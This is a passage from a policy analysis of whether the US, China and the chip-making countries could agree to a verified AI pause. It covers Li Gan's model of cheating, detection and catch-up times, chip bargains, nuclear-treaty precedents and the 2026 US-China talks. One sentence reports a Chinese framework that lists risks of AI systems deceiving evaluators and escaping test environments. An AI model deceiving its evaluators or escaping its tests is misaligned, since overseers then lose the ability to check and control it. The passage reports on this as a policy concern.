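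A shock would be most likely to move Trump if it hurt his own voters or made his government look powerless, such as a long power failure that investigators traced to an American model. But he could respond without Congress. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models out of use within hours, and a similar order after a disaster would let him claim that he had solved the problem. Some of the Republicans needed to override a veto would probably accept that, and supporters of a compute law could lose their chance to pass it before either chamber voted.

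## What would bring China and the chip-making countries into a verified pause

Even if a crisis persuaded Congress and the president, a verified pause would need the consent of foreign governments. China would have to stop training more capable models and let outsiders check that it had stopped. The countries that make AI chips or host large data centers would have to help inspectors find the hardware, and most of them would lose business.

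### What Beijing and Washington want

The Chinese government has publicly rejected a slowdown. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, argued that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. A freeze would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted, whatever the Americans' motives.

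China's distrust of American proposals to limit AI predates the pacing debate. At the two governments' 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in which its writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

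Chinese officials now take the danger more seriously than they did in Geneva. A national standards committee has issued a safety framework whose listed risks include AI systems improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the framework is only guidance. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model's training from inside the company.

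The Trump administration wants to keep the US lead in AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he sounded more flexible, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

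The United States and China would both gain from avoiding a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a pause should preserve the American lead in AI. Freezing every developer at its present level would suit the United States because it would keep that lead. China would prefer equal limits that let its companies catch up first, or compensation for staying behind.

### The countries that make and host the chips

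Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on its factories helps deter a Chinese attack. In October 2025 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected an American idea to make half the chips for the US market in Taiwan and half in the United States. A pause could reduce demand for the chips, and the United States, Taiwan's main protector, would be negotiating it with China, which claims the island.

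Beijing would also refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan has not been a member of the agency since the early 1970s. A chip inspectorate could copy that arrangement to avoid the question of Taiwan's statehood.

South Korea is both a supplier to the AI chip industry and a customer of it. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and semiconductors made up about a quarter of the country's exports by value in 2025. President Lee Jae-myung's government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 chips. A freeze on training would therefore hurt the national AI program as well as exporters.

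The Netherlands has one company to protect, ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019 under American pressure. When the United States asked for further restrictions in 2024, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account. ASML would lose orders if chipmakers stopped expanding, but it would lose much less under a pause that let chipmakers keep making chips for inference.

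A pause would threaten the Gulf states' planned data centers more than their existing ones. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with room for more than 3 million H100-equivalents. Under most pause proposals, its owners could still rent out computing for inference, but they would have to admit inspectors and might never fill the site.

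The chip-making countries have less to fear from falling behind than China does, because none of them has a frontier developer that rivals the American companies. To join a pause, they would mainly want customers, access to the best existing models and, in Taiwan and South Korea, continued American protection. Washington could also pressure them, since their chip factories depend on American software and equipment.

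### Why cheating has to show in time

In 1988 Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, gave senators a test for whether verification was good enough. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification can pass this test even if it misses minor violations.

A verified pause has to pass a political test as well as a technical one. A senator who voted for a pause would find that vote very hard to defend if China turned out to have secretly overtaken the United States. A treaty would need at least 11 Republican senators to take that risk. Chinese leaders would face a similar problem, because they suspect that American companies would keep working in secret.

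The AI Futures Project's Plan A, like the MIRI treaty, relies on chip declarations, inspections and checks on what the chips are running. It would also confine training runs to audited clusters and open each side's research to the other.

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) argues that this comparison with nuclear inspections fails. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and distinctive, whereas data centers have many ordinary uses, and a model, unlike uranium, can be copied in seconds. In his example, an outsider couldn't distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips from running a weather forecast.

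His example is a stronger argument against a low cap than against a high one. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion words and word fragments, as Meta did in 2024, takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is more than the MIRI treaty would allow, so its inspectors would have to find such runs. At the working speed and rental price used earlier, the run would occupy 1,000 H100s for six months and cost almost $9 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 200,000 H100s for ten weeks, which would be much harder to disguise as weather forecasting.

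An inspector who learns enough about a data center to verify a pause may also learn how to steal from it or attack it. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is partly why arms control is rare.

### How long a follower would take to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan estimates how quickly inspectors would have to catch a cheater. In the paper's main example, one country is six months behind the other. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from the leader's methods and models. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

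A simplified version with a constant research speed shows why. Suppose the follower starts *G* points behind, its own research closes *a* points a month, and diffusion closes a fraction *d* of the remaining gap each month. Catching up then takes ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d* months. If *G* is 100, *a* is 3.4 and *d* is 13%, the follower initially closes 16.4 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But diffusion contributes less as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes about 12 months.

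Gan then treats the pause as a bargain that each country would like to break without being caught. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't find out in time. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

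That deterrence threshold may be too low to satisfy a legislature, since a country that cheated anyway would get away with it about two-thirds of the time. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. In the example, neither country would pay for that much, because it would cost more than the 1.5 points each gains from avoiding a race. The most monitoring both would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a cheater within 12 months.

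Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause even though neither country is training better models, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and needs less time. In the main example, the two countries could sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow the agreement to last 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

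The follower in this example has very little computing power for its own research. If it had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, its catch-up time at the start of the pause would fall from 12.0 months to 4.4, even with no diffusion. It would need less than six months because it would repeat the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had then. The required monitoring is inversely proportional to the catch-up time, so it would rise by a factor of about 2.7 (12.0/4.4).

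| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, follower with much less compute | Catch-up time, follower with equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 48 | 2.0 months | 10 days |

The last row extends the model's equations to four years. China in 2026 is probably between the two columns. The weaker follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute could, whereas Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that China had about a fifth of the United States' AI supercomputer capacity.

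### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* works through a 36-month pause and shows why inspections that were good enough in the first year might be useless in the fourth. In this example, inspectors facing an equally equipped rival would by then have ten days to find a secret program and persuade a government to respond. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, an agreement with such a rival could last about five months under the paper's formula. The paper's values for money, power and survival are illustrative, so it cannot predict when a real treaty would fail.

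That rapid decline depends on growth in the number of chips, which would increase 256-fold in four years at the assumed rate. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep the response time roughly where it started, unless researchers found more efficient algorithms. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are therefore unusually important. A pause between Washington and Beijing could begin without limits on chip production, but it probably couldn't last five years without them. Those limits would also cost the chip-making countries more than any others in the treaty.

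A larger American lead would make it easier for the United States to pause, but a rival that expects to lose has less reason to comply. At the assumed cost, an agreement with an equally equipped rival is possible only if the lead is at least 11.6 months. If Trump is right that the lead is a year or more, he has more room to pause than he admits. But when Gan raises the leader's share of control in an open race from 50% to 60%, the agreement lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9, because the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating.

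Letting China draw level before the freeze might make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would remove the time that a lead provides. The danger of cheating in the model would then have to depend on something else, such as how far ahead a secret program must get to be decisive. If that took a 12-month lead, the agreement could last 12.4 months, but if six months were enough, no agreement would be possible.

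The two governments could also agree to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. In the model, this makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to 25.5 months. But Li Gan has to assume that a country that caught the other cheating would restart its own program. If both governments thought racing was extremely dangerous, as advocates of a pause do, the threat to resume racing would be hard to believe.

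The model leaves out some things that could help, such as a reputation for keeping agreements and the chance to renegotiate. It also leaves out false alarms and the security risk of letting inspectors in. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the main example the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. If governments cared only about getting there first, they would have much more time to respond.

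### Chips in exchange for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue that China's main objection is to being made permanently second. They think it won't accept a deal that does this, so Washington needs something to trade. They propose using the threat of restricting China's chip supply to get an agreement that slows both countries. China would pace its AI development, and the United States would not cut off the chips.

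China depends on foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of the country's AI computing power comes through a cloud-rental loophole that the US Commerce Department moved to close on 16 November. The new rule caps the computing that overseas data centers can rent to Chinese companies and requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed by ChinaTalk, thinks the rule is good but has gaps. One danger is that Chinese companies will rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

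Losing those chips might not hurt China enough to force a deal. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so losing two-fifths of its compute would slow China's own research by about 23%. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that a 25% cut extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. A six-week delay is minor compared with accepting inspections and a long pause. A country that relied less on copying would suffer somewhat more, and a years-long ban could do more damage if Chinese factories failed to catch up.

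Beijing has also made itself less vulnerable to threats to withhold chips. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, but their government indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Threatening to withhold a chip that China is already refusing would achieve little, and restricting its access to rented computing is a stronger threat.

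China can retaliate too. It controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones. Trump backed down in 2025 after Beijing restricted exports. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that American data centers also rely on many Chinese components. An all-out supply war might slow AI in both countries, but neither could verify the other's slowdown.

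Washington's record makes its promises as hard to believe as its threats. Trump allowed some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after retreating from 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Beijing could conclude that the administration will sell almost anything at the right price. If Congress adds chip controls to the defense bill, as GZERO Media expected in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the president will have less to offer in a negotiation.

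American chipmakers would have good reason to support the chip sales in this bargain and oppose the limits on training. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, once estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, or about 12% of Nvidia's annualized data center sales. If pacing reduced its other sales by more than that, Nvidia's total sales would fall even if it won the whole Chinese market. Nvidia may have less influence now, since Huang resigned after the revelations about its customer Megaspeed.

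Giving China chips in return for joining the agreement would also make it harder to police, because the United States would have less time to respond to cheating as China's computing power approached its own. A safer version would send chips only to monitored data centers that ran finished models. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, which would keep a fixed American advantage. Officials could allow better chips if China complied and worse ones if it cheated. But Beijing fears an openly fixed American advantage.

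### What the nuclear bargain offered

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set up a similar exchange among dozens of countries. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called on states with that technology to share it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined.

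A similar deal for AI could offer the Gulf states, South Korea and the Netherlands inference chips and access to advanced models if they kept unapproved training off their territory. Their computing sites would need inspectors, as civilian reactors do. Some countries needed pressure as well as technology to give up nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both abandoned secret weapons programs under pressure from the United States, whose protection they needed.

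The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for China's place in a pause, because it permanently divided countries into those recognised as nuclear powers and those that had to forgo nuclear weapons. China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud designed to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb a year later. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. That history suggests China would accept an AI agreement as a member of the top class, but not as a country that stops competing in AI in exchange for chips. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set the same ceilings for both, are a better precedent.

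The IAEA also sets its detection deadlines by how quickly material could be made into a weapon. It aims to detect within a month any diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year any diversion of material that needs much more processing. A chip inspectorate could similarly set its schedule by how soon a hidden cluster could overtake the frontier. It would have to keep shortening that schedule as chips improved, whereas the time needed to turn plutonium into a bomb has changed little.

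### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing in spring 2026 and revived stalled talks. The two governments already had one modest AI agreement, reached by Biden and Xi in November 2024, to keep the technology out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced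 models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The incident channel will need new domestic rules in both countries before it can do much. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and might need technical staff to handle them. The United States does not yet have a federal law imposing this general duty, so a reporting bill that seems modest in Congress could also help diplomacy with China.

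Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China's official news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

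By early December neither government had publicly committed to slowing AI development, limiting training or letting the other inspect its data centers. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments can currently achieve, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. The dialogue could still help a later president, because officials who had already agreed on what counts as an incident would find it easier to agree on how to define a forbidden training run.

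### Whether one country's limits would matter

Koonin doubts that any international agreement would hold. He expects countries to cheat on AI limits when complying would require much sacrifice, as he thinks they have done with climate agreements. He expects democracies to comply visibly, while authoritarian governments could treat the rules as optional. He also thinks voters would eventually refuse to give up better medicine and faster economic growth. A pause that left existing models in use would weaken the objection about voters, but patients would still wait longer for treatments that only a better model could help discover.

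He argues against acting alone because no single jurisdiction can limit what capabilities exist when researchers publish their methods, companies sell computing power around the world, and dozens of countries develop AI. An American cap would constrain American companies and leave everyone else free to continue.

This is literally true, but it understates how much other countries depend on the United States. Casar's point that an American pause would leave Chinese developers with less to copy applies here too, and the 81% diffusion share in *Agreements Have a Clock* appears to support it. But Gan calculated that percentage from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up, rather than from measurements. Even if the share were much smaller, an American limit would still slow China, though by less.

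Slowing the follower also doesn't necessarily make the world safer. In the model, an American cap on monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it delays American companies just when AI is most dangerous and gives an unrestrained China time to reach the same level. A 12-month American pause that moves research computing into safety work lowers the chance to 29%, but China catches up as the pause ends. The percentages depend on invented inputs, but the timing still matters for diplomacy, because a president who paused first would have at most about a year to get China to join, and perhaps only a few months if China had as much compute as the United States.
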